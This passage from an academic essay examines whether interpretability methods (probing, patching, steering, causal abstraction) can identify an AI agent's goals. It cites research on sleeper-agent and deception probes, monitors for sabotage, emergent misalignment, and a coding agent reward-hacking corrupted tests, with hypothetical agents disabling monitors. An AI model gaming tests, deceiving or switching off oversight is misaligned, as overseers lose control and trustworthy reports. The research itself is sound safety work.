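The failures have at least three possible explanations. First, the map at the formatting tokens may be a mere correlate, a summary that the model never uses because it can attend to the grid itself. Second, the map may be redundant, because by the time a researcher patches layer 15, other tokens may already have copied the original information from earlier layers, and the model's written reasoning may repeat it. Third, one layer at one token may be the wrong part to test. Arghal and colleagues lean towards the third explanation and suggest that the information is spread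 across layers.

The 456 failures don't show which of these explanations is right. Some of the single-layer patches were at the grid tokens, which the model has to use to solve the task. If the test missed the model's use of those tokens, it could easily have missed its use of a map as well. The failure of all-layer patching at the formatting tokens is better evidence that the map is only a correlate, although the study's appendix makes the broader claim that all-layer patching always worked.

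A more informative experiment would first block the model's later steps from attending to the grid and then patch the formatting tokens. If the move then changed, the map would at least be a backup.

Any failed intervention raises the question of whether the method could have succeeded. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a probe predicted how firmly an agent had settled on an action with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used only length. Edits at the same place did not reliably control the action. The paper warns against concluding that the representation is causally irrelevant, partly because no direction is known to steer that model.

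In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used the same method on four models, which makes the results easier to compare. They decoded which category an item belonged to, such as "Cetacea" for a dolphin, and then tried to change the model's answer by editing the activations. For organisms, decoding was 90% accurate in Llama 3.2 3B and editing worked 65% of the time. In Qwen3 14B, decoding was 80% accurate, but editing worked only 12% of the time. Since editing often worked in Llama, its low success rate in Qwen is more likely to reflect a real difference in how the models use the information.

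### Separating reading from use

A probe's own direction can serve as the target of an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey, researchers remove the component of the activations h that lies along the probe's direction w, and check whether behaviour changes:

*new h = h − (h · w ÷ w · w) × w*

Removing the information that a probe decodes is an inhibition experiment, so a null result may only mean that a backup mechanism compensated. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a small example. The network's activations encoded how deeply brackets were nested, but removing that information from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder test sets. Interventions inside the attention calculation still showed that the same directions help determine where the network attends.

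A network can fail to use information that can be read out of its activations, and it can also use information that cannot be read out. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The network splits the image into patches, each with its own token, and computes its answer from an extra token called CLS. The researchers ran it on an image of two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed, then copied the activations of the remaining shape from the first run into the second. That shape was present in both images, so the correct count was still one, but when they copied the activations at a middle layer, the network output two.

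The remaining shape's token had therefore picked up some information about the total, even though linear probes recovered the count from such tokens only weakly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from these tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching them had no effect on the answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token passed 90% by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only near the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still writing new information into CLS, which would explain why a patch there doesn't last.

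The result in the last layer is unsurprising, since the network computes its answer from CLS and the other tokens can no longer affect it. The middle layers matter more for the search for hidden goals, because a team that relied on linear probes could have dismissed tokens that were driving the answer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

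Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Ablating features that ranked highly only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped about 1%. The model still gave a valid answer every time.

These results are less damaging to the probe than the paper's title suggests. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction did matter. When features were chosen by how active they were as well as by their alignment with the probe, 17.6% of answers flipped. But the probe's weights alone are not a reliable guide to which components matter. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from "true" to "false" and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the researchers had not found a way to control dishonesty.

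Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when in training a readable direction starts to influence behaviour. The study tested six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, each at eight saved points in training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could identify the target answer almost perfectly in every model. The largest model's own answers were close to chance early on and became fairly reliable only at the last saved point. Steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training step. It pushed the answer the wrong way in four early cases and helped in one, but the helpful effect was gone by the next saved point.

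In Xun's results, readable representations mostly never became causal, although the paper's subtitle says that representations become readable before they become causal. Xun accepts that the single positive result in 48 comparisons may be noise, and chance alone should produce about two results this extreme. In the two largest models, the noise was greater than the largest effect in the study, so Xun could have missed small effects.

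The probes' early success is also suspicious, because a model that can barely do a task has probably not computed the answer. The probes may instead be detecting a cue in the prompt that almost any network would preserve in its activations. Running the same probes on an untrained network would test this.

### What a probe for a goal is good for

A monitor for AI agents can use a direction in a model's activations that correlates with harmful behaviour, even if that direction plays no part in causing it. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its input. The probe uses the difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It needed no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Its AUROC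 was over 99%, meaning that it nearly always scored a run with the trigger higher than one without.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) found that probes for sabotage and deception outperformed every text monitor that looked only at the agent's actions, while using a fraction of the compute. It warns that false positives may be a problem in practice. For example, if one run in 10,000 involves sabotage, and a probe catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of harmless runs, only about one alarm in 106 will be real. The probe would still reduce the number of runs that need a more resource-intensive review by about 99%.

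A probe that tracks a correlate of its target is reliable only while the correlation holds. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares two kinds of truth probe, one trained only on cases where the model complied and the other on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases. On deceptive answers, the first kind had an AUROC near zero at the final layer, so it ranked almost everything the wrong way round, while the second kind scored 1.000. When a model always answers truthfully, the true answer and the answer it is about to give coincide, much like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun, so a probe trained only on such cases may learn to track either.

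The best probe also depends on the type of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which threats they care about and train probes for those.

A company could therefore reasonably use a probe for "intends to escape oversight" to decide which runs to pause or review and which activations to ablate or patch first. But it should not claim to have found the agent's goal, or treat a negative result as proof that the goal is absent. *Telling FIBS* raises the possibility that a model schemes only while a particular persona is active, in which case a probe may detect nothing in tests under ordinary conditions.

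## Interventions that change behaviour without finding a component

A team with a promising probe for sabotage will probably try steering next. Suppose that adding the probe's direction makes an agent sabotage its job, and subtracting it makes the agent stop. These results don't show that the direction is a component of the sabotage mechanism, because an intervention can change behaviour through a pathway that the network never uses on its own. For example, unit h4 of the toy agent controls where the agent goes only when its activation is many times its normal size.

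### Steering beyond the natural range

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways of this kind in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They set each planted unit to activate only above a threshold just beyond the highest value any test prompt produced, so the units stayed inactive on every test prompt and the models answered as before. Liu and Chen could also switch the units off, so they knew exactly which interventions depended on them.

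In one of Liu and Chen's tasks, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". To find a direction for gender, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it gives the intended answers as often as possible. They ran this search on the unmodified models, so it could not have learned to use the units planted in the modified ones. They then patched along the direction in the modified models, scaling the change by random factors of up to four. In the three larger models, the planted units supplied most of the effect in 31% to 63% of successful patches, excluding one type of pathway they designed to be hard to detect. These rates depend on what Liu and Chen planted, so they are not estimates for ordinary models.

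A researcher can check for exaggeration by recording activations on many ordinary prompts, projecting them onto the steering direction, and seeing whether the steered values fall within that range. But a steering vector can also produce an unnatural combination without any exaggeration. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It reads four activations, a to d, and one of its units computes:

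*unit = a + b − c − d, or 0 if that is negative*

Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 for all four. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now has the value 0.5, and it alone makes the network answer A. Adding the same vector to the other class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 1), also makes the network answer A, but through a different unit that class A inputs do use.

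Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, measure the size of a push in a way that takes combinations into account:

*size = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)*

Here δ is the vector they add, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much natural activations vary, both individually and together. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a size of about 1.03. Raising one and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47, because they rarely move in opposite directions. The measure can still miss curved patterns, such as Nanda's two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle, because it treats the centre of the circle as perfectly typical.

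Even a push of natural size may change behaviour only because almost any disturbance would. The control is to steer with random vectors of the same size. If the chosen vector were nothing special, it would have a larger effect than all of 19 random ones only one time in 20. The sizes should match by the formula above, not just in ordinary length. A random vector points mostly along dimensions in which activations hardly vary, so at the same length it may be a much bigger disturbance than the chosen one.

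Researchers also have to check for side effects, such as incoherent writing or worse performance on other tasks, because an intervention can stop an agent from deleting the monitoring code just by impairing the agent so much that it can't find the code.

### Waking a dormant pathway

The risk of an unnatural route is greater when an optimiser chooses the direction, because it will use anything that works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

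*h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x*

*output = 2 × h2 + h3*

The network copies its input through h3, since h1 has no effect on the output and h2 is 0 on every natural input. We can take a run with x = 1 and patch in the sum of h1 and h2 from a run with x = 5, leaving their difference unchanged. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the network's stored copy of the input. The patch actually used h1, which only correlates with the input, to make h2 nonzero, and no natural input does that.

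Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal in the layer-8 MLP, which the earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

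| What the patch replaces | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing a single direction within it nearly halved the model's preference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, the researchers found a direction with a stronger effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked, which is good evidence that the model uses the direction DAS found there.

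Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that such results are discoveries about how networks represent information, not illusions. They applied the test to h3, which is supposed to be the right direction in the small network. The output weights also ignore part of h3. When they removed that part, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 moved the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject the right direction.

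This result depends on the vector's length. Removing part of a direction shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues used the shortened one. If it is rescaled to its original length, the output is 5 again. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading mixture of h1 and h2, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden units and both directions reduce to it. With shortened vectors, the misleading direction even scores higher, at 2.6. The test is therefore useless in the small network, as Wu and colleagues say, though not for quite the reason they give. The test can work better in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has hundreds of dimensions.

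Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a network often contribute to the same task, so a part that shifts the preference by nearly half still matters. Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, are easier to criticise because they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Each direction may therefore only produce one particular answer.

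The planted pathways help settle part of this dispute because the correct verdict is known in advance. Liu and Chen ran DAS on models that already contained the pathways. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on them, again excluding the type that is hard to detect. On a task about matching verbs to subjects, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Common measures of distance from natural activations did not reveal this reliance. On the gender task, patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than patches that worked properly.

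Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in unmodified models. They limited later neurons to the values they take on natural prompts and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. Among successful patches of the standard kinds, at most 0.8% depended heavily on values outside those limits. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred DAS from using the direction it had found before and the main direction of variation, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task depended on values outside the limits.

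Makelov and colleagues were right that an optimiser will often use an available dormant pathway, but nobody has shown that such pathways commonly mislead researchers in ordinary models. The check could also have missed many cases. It caught 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the more conspicuous planted pathways, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of activations was unnatural.

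Researchers can reduce the risk by penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the DAS search. In GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes on the gender task that came through the conspicuous pathways from nearly all to under 5%. DAS still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases.

### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also activate dormant parts of a network, which may make up for the loss. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), where they worked out how GPT-2 Small picks the name "Mary". When they disabled the three main heads that copy the name, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over.

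McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), after the monster that grows new heads. They ablated single attention layers in a larger language model and found that later layers compensated. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts at random during training and so gives a network an obvious reason to develop backups. The effect of an ablation is therefore a difference:

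*drop in the output = contribution removed − compensation*

If an attention head adds 2 to the model's preference for a name and its backups make up 1.5 when it is removed, the preference drops by only 0.5, a quarter of what the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate for the ablation of a single attention head, but the compensation was incomplete and varied considerably between prompts. Some of it comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. A language model rescales the residual stream before its final step, so if an ablation reduces the stream's length from 10 to 9, everything that remains has about 11% more weight.

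Compensation can hide a real component, but it can also make something else look like one. After disabling the main heads, a researcher might disable the backups as well, see the model fail, and conclude that the backups belong to the mechanism by which the model normally picks names. To rule this out, the researcher has to measure what the backups contribute in the intact model. If they contribute only after the main heads are disabled, they belong to a different mechanism.

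Compensation also makes the exceptional result in Qwen2.5-7B harder to interpret. Liu and Chen warn that later layers may react to the limits on neurons, which could make an answer seem to depend more on unusual activity than it did.

### OpenAI's persona features

Emergent misalignment provides a stronger case for steering. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Later that year, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by a team at OpenAI, investigated the mechanism. The team used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that had become more active after such training. The most important one responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it a "toxic persona" feature.

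Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models made such answers less common. These experiments fit MIE well if the input is the extra training and the output is a malicious answer:

| MIE condition | What the OpenAI team did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Subtracted the direction from retrained models | Yes |
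| Stimulation | Added the direction to the original model | Yes |
| Recording | Compared the feature before and after the extra training | Yes |
| Matching | Chose steering strengths by their effect, with a limit on incoherent answers | Uncertain |

The limit on incoherence guards against gross damage, but steering can still push the feature outside the range that retraining produces. A more direct test would be to run both models on the same question and set the feature in the original model to its value in the retrained one. If the answer then became malicious, the change that retraining makes to the feature would be enough to cause it. The team also steered with many other features that had become more active, and most had much less effect. This comparison is more demanding than one with random directions.

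The feature is therefore probably a component of the mechanism behind the malicious answers. But those answers were mostly replies to single questions, and a model can give malicious answers without trying to bring anything about. The experiments did not test whether the model would pursue one outcome by different means in different situations, as a claim about a goal would require. They explain a style of response, or perhaps a character that the model adopts. To connect the feature to a goal, researchers could amplify it in an agent and see whether the agent still pursues the same harmful outcome when they block its usual way of reaching it.

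### How selective steering is now

Steering is still fairly imprecise on a broad range of tasks. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several steering methods with plain instructions on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, they derived steering directions from prompts with and without an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, and then steered the model without giving the instruction. No steering method got a model to end its answer with "Hope this helps!", and with its best steering method, each model complied in 28% to 39% of cases, compared with 90% to 96% for written instructions.

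Some of the side effects were large. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering along a probe's direction shortened the model's reasoning by 22.8%, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Asking the model for shorter reasoning cut its length by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%. Steering did slightly better than instructions on tool-use tasks with several turns, though the highest success rate on any model was 10.5%.

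Meek and colleagues had much more success with one specific behaviour, a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure's designers wanted. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, working as a coding agent, problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into its code. They built one steering direction from the difference between reasoning that leads to cheating and reasoning that rejects it, and optimised another to make honest statements more likely.

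| Intervention | Cheated on corrupted tests | Solved the original problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Written rules against cheating | 2% | 77% |
| Difference direction, with a cap | 3% | 77% |
| Difference direction, subtracted throughout | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised direction, added throughout | 0% | 82% |

Each steering row gives results for one steering strength. The cap changed an activation only when it went too far in the cheating direction, which disturbs the model less than pushing every activation. Each rate comes from 60 runs, so a drop in ability of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

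The solve rate stayed stable, so general confusion is an unlikely explanation for the drop in cheating. But the study reports no runs with random directions, and it tested steering towards cheating only in short stories, not in the coding tasks. The optimised direction worked best, yet a method for translating directions into words returned mostly numerals for it. Directions like this most need a check for dormant pathways.

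The difference direction affects more than cheating. Adding it while the model wrote stories about people facing an awkward question raised the share of protagonists who lied from 33% to 56%. Subtracting it lowered the share only to 27%, and made lying more common in a story about an exaggerated résumé. The direction may therefore be related to dishonesty in general, although these additions and subtractions were at least twice as large as those in the coding tasks.

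A further complication is that the model usually submitted an answer right after rejecting a cheat. Meek and colleagues found that subtracting the direction pushes the model towards both rejecting cheating and finishing its task. An agent that gives up and submits a failing solution would count as honest in their results, whether it objected to cheating or was just inclined to stop. They had already isolated the part of the direction unrelated to approaching the next action, so a next experiment could steer with that part alone to see whether cheating still falls.

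## Parts and levels in a neural network

Researchers can apply mutual manipulability, MIE and No De-Coupling only to candidate parts that have already been picked out. An anatomist can usually see where one organ ends and the next begins, but a network is a long calculation that researchers can divide into neurons, attention heads, directions or blocks of layers. They also talk about levels, for example when they place a model's goal "above" the neurons that carry it out. Nobody can assess such a claim without knowing what counts as a part and what counts as a level.

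### Levels inside one mechanism

On Craver's account, levels exist only within a particular mechanism. A mechanism's components are one level below the mechanism as a whole, and their own components are another level down. Craver and colleagues describe the worm's retreat when touched at three levels: the movement of the whole animal, the firing neurons and twitching muscles, and the channels and ions that make neurons fire. If an ion channel in a touch neuron and a cell in the gut don't belong to the same mechanism, the question of which is at the higher level has no answer. The touch and the backward movement have no level in this hierarchy, because they are the boundaries of the process.

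People also use "level" in other senses:

| Kind of level | What lies one level below | Example in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A component of the mechanism | The head that carries the plural, within the process of choosing "are" |
| Size | Something smaller | A neuron, compared with a layer |
| Realization | Another property of the same thing, which gives it the first one | The pattern of numbers that makes an activation represent a plural |
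| Marr's levels | A more concrete account of the same system | The steps for matching verbs to subjects, compared with the fact that the model matches them |

The neuroscientist David Marr set out his three levels in 1982. For a cash register, the computational level is what the machine computes and why. It adds prices because that gives the total owed. The algorithmic level is how it represents the prices and the steps it uses to add them, such as adding digit by digit with carrying. The implementational level is the gears or circuits that perform those steps. All three levels describe the same machine, so they are closer to levels of realization than to levels of mechanism, which relate a whole to its parts.

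A network's layers are successive stages, not levels in any of these senses, although researchers often speak of "higher" layers. Layer 5 finishes before layer 20 begins, so activity in layer 5 can cause activity in layer 20 in the ordinary way.

### "The goal made this neuron fire"

Causes must be separate from their effects, so a whole can't cause its own parts to act. Craver and colleagues give the example of an action potential, the brief electrical spike in a nerve cell, which rises to a peak and then falls. The spike doesn't cause its rising phase, because that phase is part of it. The rising phase causes the peak and the fall, but it can't cause the whole spike, because it would then have to cause itself. Causation between levels of one mechanism is therefore impossible in either direction.

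Suppose that a neuron becomes active just before an agent switches off its monitor, and a researcher reports that the agent's goal of finishing the job made the neuron fire. If "goal" means the agent's whole pursuit of a finished job, from the prompt to the command, the neuron's activity is part of that pursuit and can't be an effect of it. Craver and William Bechtel proposed in 2007 that such statements combine a causal claim with a constitutive one. The researcher could say:

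- *Causal:* the text about the deadline activated a feature at layer 12, which activated the neuron at layer 20.
- *Constitutive:* both activities are components of the process by which the agent pursues a finished job.

Patching can test the causal claim, and MIE can support the constitutive one. The original sentence gives no indication of what to test.

The researcher might instead use "goal" for something inside the network, such as a direction at layer 12 that encodes the finished job. The sentence is then an ordinary causal claim about an earlier part and a later one. It may well be true, but the researcher still has to show that the direction should be called a goal. A whole can also cause things outside itself. For example, an agent's pursuit of a finished job can cause a server to crash, because the server is not part of the agent.

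### Neurons, heads, directions and weights

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), argues that neural networks are mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. An image classifier passes an input through organised parts that each transform it, then outputs a probability for each class. Under stable conditions, it does this with the regularity that mechanists expect.

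One objection is that a network's parts aren't concrete enough. Strict mechanists want an explanation to include the physical details, but a "neuron" is usually a number in an array, and the chip that computes it contains no corresponding node. Rabiza replies that a description of a network's functions is a mechanism sketch, which leaves out the hardware but still limits what hardware could run it. He also borrows the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's argument that even a Turing machine that exists only on paper has a tape and a device that reads it, and that their organised activities explain what the machine computes.

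This seems enough for interpretability. Ablating a neuron has the same effect on the calculation whichever chip runs it, so the relevant parts are parts of the calculation. Several kinds of part are available:

- Neurons are easy to identify, but many of them respond to unrelated concepts.
- Attention heads are also built into the design, but nothing guarantees that each does only one job.
- Weights, the parameters that set the strength of connections, are standing conditions if the phenomenon is how a trained model responds to different prompts. It seems more natural to count them as the organisation of the mechanism, since they determine how one part's activity affects another's.
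- Directions can combine any number of neurons, so there are infinitely many of them.

Rabiza describes how Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to break a layer of 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. A human rater who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. But the researchers could choose the number of features, fewer for a coarser picture or more for a finer one, so the method doesn't reveal how many parts the layer has.

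A direction isn't a part in the spatial sense. If two neurons have activations a and b, then a + b and a − b are different directions, yet each involves both neurons. The parthood conditions in MM and No De-Coupling were written for things with a location, like cells, but location can't distinguish one direction from another within the same layer.

Timing still matters, because a direction has to be active between the input and the output. The causal tests, including Matching, still apply. A third criterion is independence. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) require that an intervention on one variable leave the others unchanged, and that two such interventions give the same result in either order. The sum and the difference meet both requirements. With a = 3 and b = 1, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. A researcher can raise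 the sum to 10 and keep the difference at 2 by setting a to 6 and b to 4. Setting the difference to 0 then puts both neurons at 5, and making the two changes in the opposite order gives the same result.

Sparse autoencoder features can't all be independent in this way. The layer contains only 512 numbers, so changing one of the 4,000 features will disturb others. The disturbance may be small if few features are active at once, but researchers should measure it before they treat each feature as a separate part.

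### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists never say what makes a part a good one. Her example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. In the textbook explanation, channels open, sodium and calcium flow in, and small sacs release their contents. A rival explanation divides the cell into four chunks from end to end. The neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitter.

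The rival account is true, and its parts are organised and causally connected, but it explains very little. Franklin-Hall calls this a carving error. Describing the same cell atom by atom would be a zooming error, because the parts would be real but far too small.

Craver's requirements for real parts don't exclude the quarter-neuron chunks. Scientists can detect the chunks' properties with several independent methods, manipulate them to change other things, and find them in healthy cells. Their relevant properties are also as stable as the behaviour they explain. Requiring the greatest possible stability would exclude the chunks, but it would also favour the particles of basic physics over proteins and membranes. The chunks even pass MM, since changing what a chunk receives can change what the cell releases, and exposing the cell to neurotransmitter changes every chunk.

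The problem also affects levels, because Craver defines the next level down by a mechanism's components. Franklin-Hall argues that this definition is incomplete without a way to tell components from mere pieces. She considers accepting whatever parts scientists use, but thinks this would reduce philosophy to reporting on science. Interpretability researchers couldn't rely on that solution anyway, because they disagree about which parts to use.

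A researcher can just as easily construct a quarter-network by dividing a 40-layer agent into four blocks of ten layers and testing the second block's whole output. Zeroing that output prevents the agent from switching off its monitor. Replacing it at every token with the output from a run in which the agent switched off the monitor makes the agent do so again. The output also differs between runs in which the agent switches off the monitor and runs in which it doesn't, and the copied values are natural. The block therefore passes MIE, but we learn little from this result.

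Stating the phenomenon as a contrast helps rule out some bad ways of dividing the network. Suppose someone asks why the CoinRun agent goes to the end of the level rather than to the coin. The output of a quarter of the network probably varies with the positions of both, so citing it doesn't answer the question. A direction that varies with the position of the end of the level but not with the coin's would at least begin to answer it. But many different divisions of the network could supply such a part, so the contrast doesn't identify a single best division.

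### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction approaches the problem from the other side. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that might explain the behaviour, and then look for parts of the network that play the roles of its variables. The algorithm matches the network if interventions on the two have corresponding effects:

*translation of (network after an intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention*

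A small agent shows how this works. It chooses between a left door with L pieces of cheese behind it and a right door with R pieces. L is 1 or 3, and R is 0 or 2. The agent has two hidden units:

*u = L + R, v = L − R*

*go left if v is positive, otherwise go right*

The hypothesis is that the agent maximises cheese. The algorithm stores a value for each door and chooses the higher one:

*value of left = L, value of right = R*

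An alignment map specifies where in the network each variable is. Neither hidden unit equals the value of a door, but two directions do:

*value of left = (u + v) ÷ 2, value of right = (u − v) ÷ 2*

The standard test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that copies the value of one variable from one run into another. Suppose the agent faces 3 pieces on the left and 2 on the right, so that u = 5 and v = 1. In another run it faces 1 piece on the left and none on the right. It goes left in both runs. Copying the value of left from the second run into the first gives the algorithm 1 for left and 2 for right, so the agent should now go right. In the network, the same change makes u = 3 and v = −1, and the agent does go right.

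Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The four possible runs can be paired in 16 ways. The two directions give an IIA of 100%. Copying only u or only v in place of the value of left gives 75%.

Trained networks can have a similar arrangement. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judged whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that both contained two identical objects or neither did. In earlier work, Geiger and others had failed to find groups of neurons that corresponded to the steps "compare the first pair" and "compare the second pair". Geiger and colleagues later found these steps by rotating the activations, which is the same kind of operation as moving from u and v to the two values, apart from a change of scale.

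The levels in causal abstraction differ from Craver's. Grouping several neurons into one variable resembles assembling parts into a whole, but rotating the activations only redescribes the same state. The value of left is a property of the two units together, much as in a level of realization. So it would be a mistake to say that the value of left caused u to be 5, though the value of left can cause what the agent does next.

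A high IIA also means little if the algorithm has hardly any structure. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and examined which of them it had added by each layer. Each number had its own location in the early layers, but by layer 11 only the total did. No interesting algorithm fitted every input in the layers between. But an algorithm whose only inner variable was the final total had perfect accuracy at every layer, since each layer must contain whatever determines the answer. Similarly, a "maximiser" whose only inner variable is the chosen action will match any agent that makes the same choices.

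### Any algorithm can match any network

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a naive view of computation, physical systems implement computations far too easily, because someone can always pair a system's states with the steps of a program. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also have parts and causal relations that match those of the program. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, which might protect it from the objection.

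Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it isn't. Their theorem allows any alignment map that relabels a layer's activations reversibly, however complicated it is. It has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all texts and all digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
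4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly under interchange interventions. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. They cite evidence that the third usually holds in practice, though it can fail in some language models.

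The proof constructs a map that contains the right answers. Each input produces a different activation, so the map can give each activation a set of new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input. An interchange intervention then combines coordinates from different inputs. If no ordinary run produces that combination, the map can translate it into any unused activation. By the third assumption, some activations lead to the output that the algorithm requires, so the map uses one of those. An unused one is always available because there are uncountably many suitable activations and only countably many inputs.

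Matching does not exclude this trick, even though the chosen activations never occur in ordinary runs. If an activation makes the agent go left, a slightly altered version normally will too. The map can therefore use activations almost indistinguishable from natural ones, as long as the agent gives the required answer on some ordinary input.

The fifth assumption, that the algorithm gives the same outputs as the network, rules out some claims about goals. For example, the theorem can't be used to show that an agent that runs past the coin is a coin maximiser. But on the training levels, a coin maximiser, an end-of-level maximiser and a table that lists a move for every screen could all produce the same moves. If the agent's network meets the assumptions, a suitable map exists for each of them. So if maps are unrestricted, "this network implements a maximiser of G" means only that the network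 behaves like one on the inputs in question.

### Alignment with untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from data. They trained the maps on a small three-layer network that compared two pairs with more than 99% accuracy. Linear maps matched the two-comparison algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which would suggest that the network had stopped using the separate comparisons by then. Flexible non-linear maps removed this apparent difference, with IIA close to perfect in every layer.

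They then applied flexible maps to untrained networks with random weights and still got an IIA of over 80%. For language models, the task was to complete a sentence that names two people and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to" by supplying the other name. The algorithm's inner variable recorded the order in which the names appeared.

| Pythia models | Could they do the task? | IIA with a flexible map |
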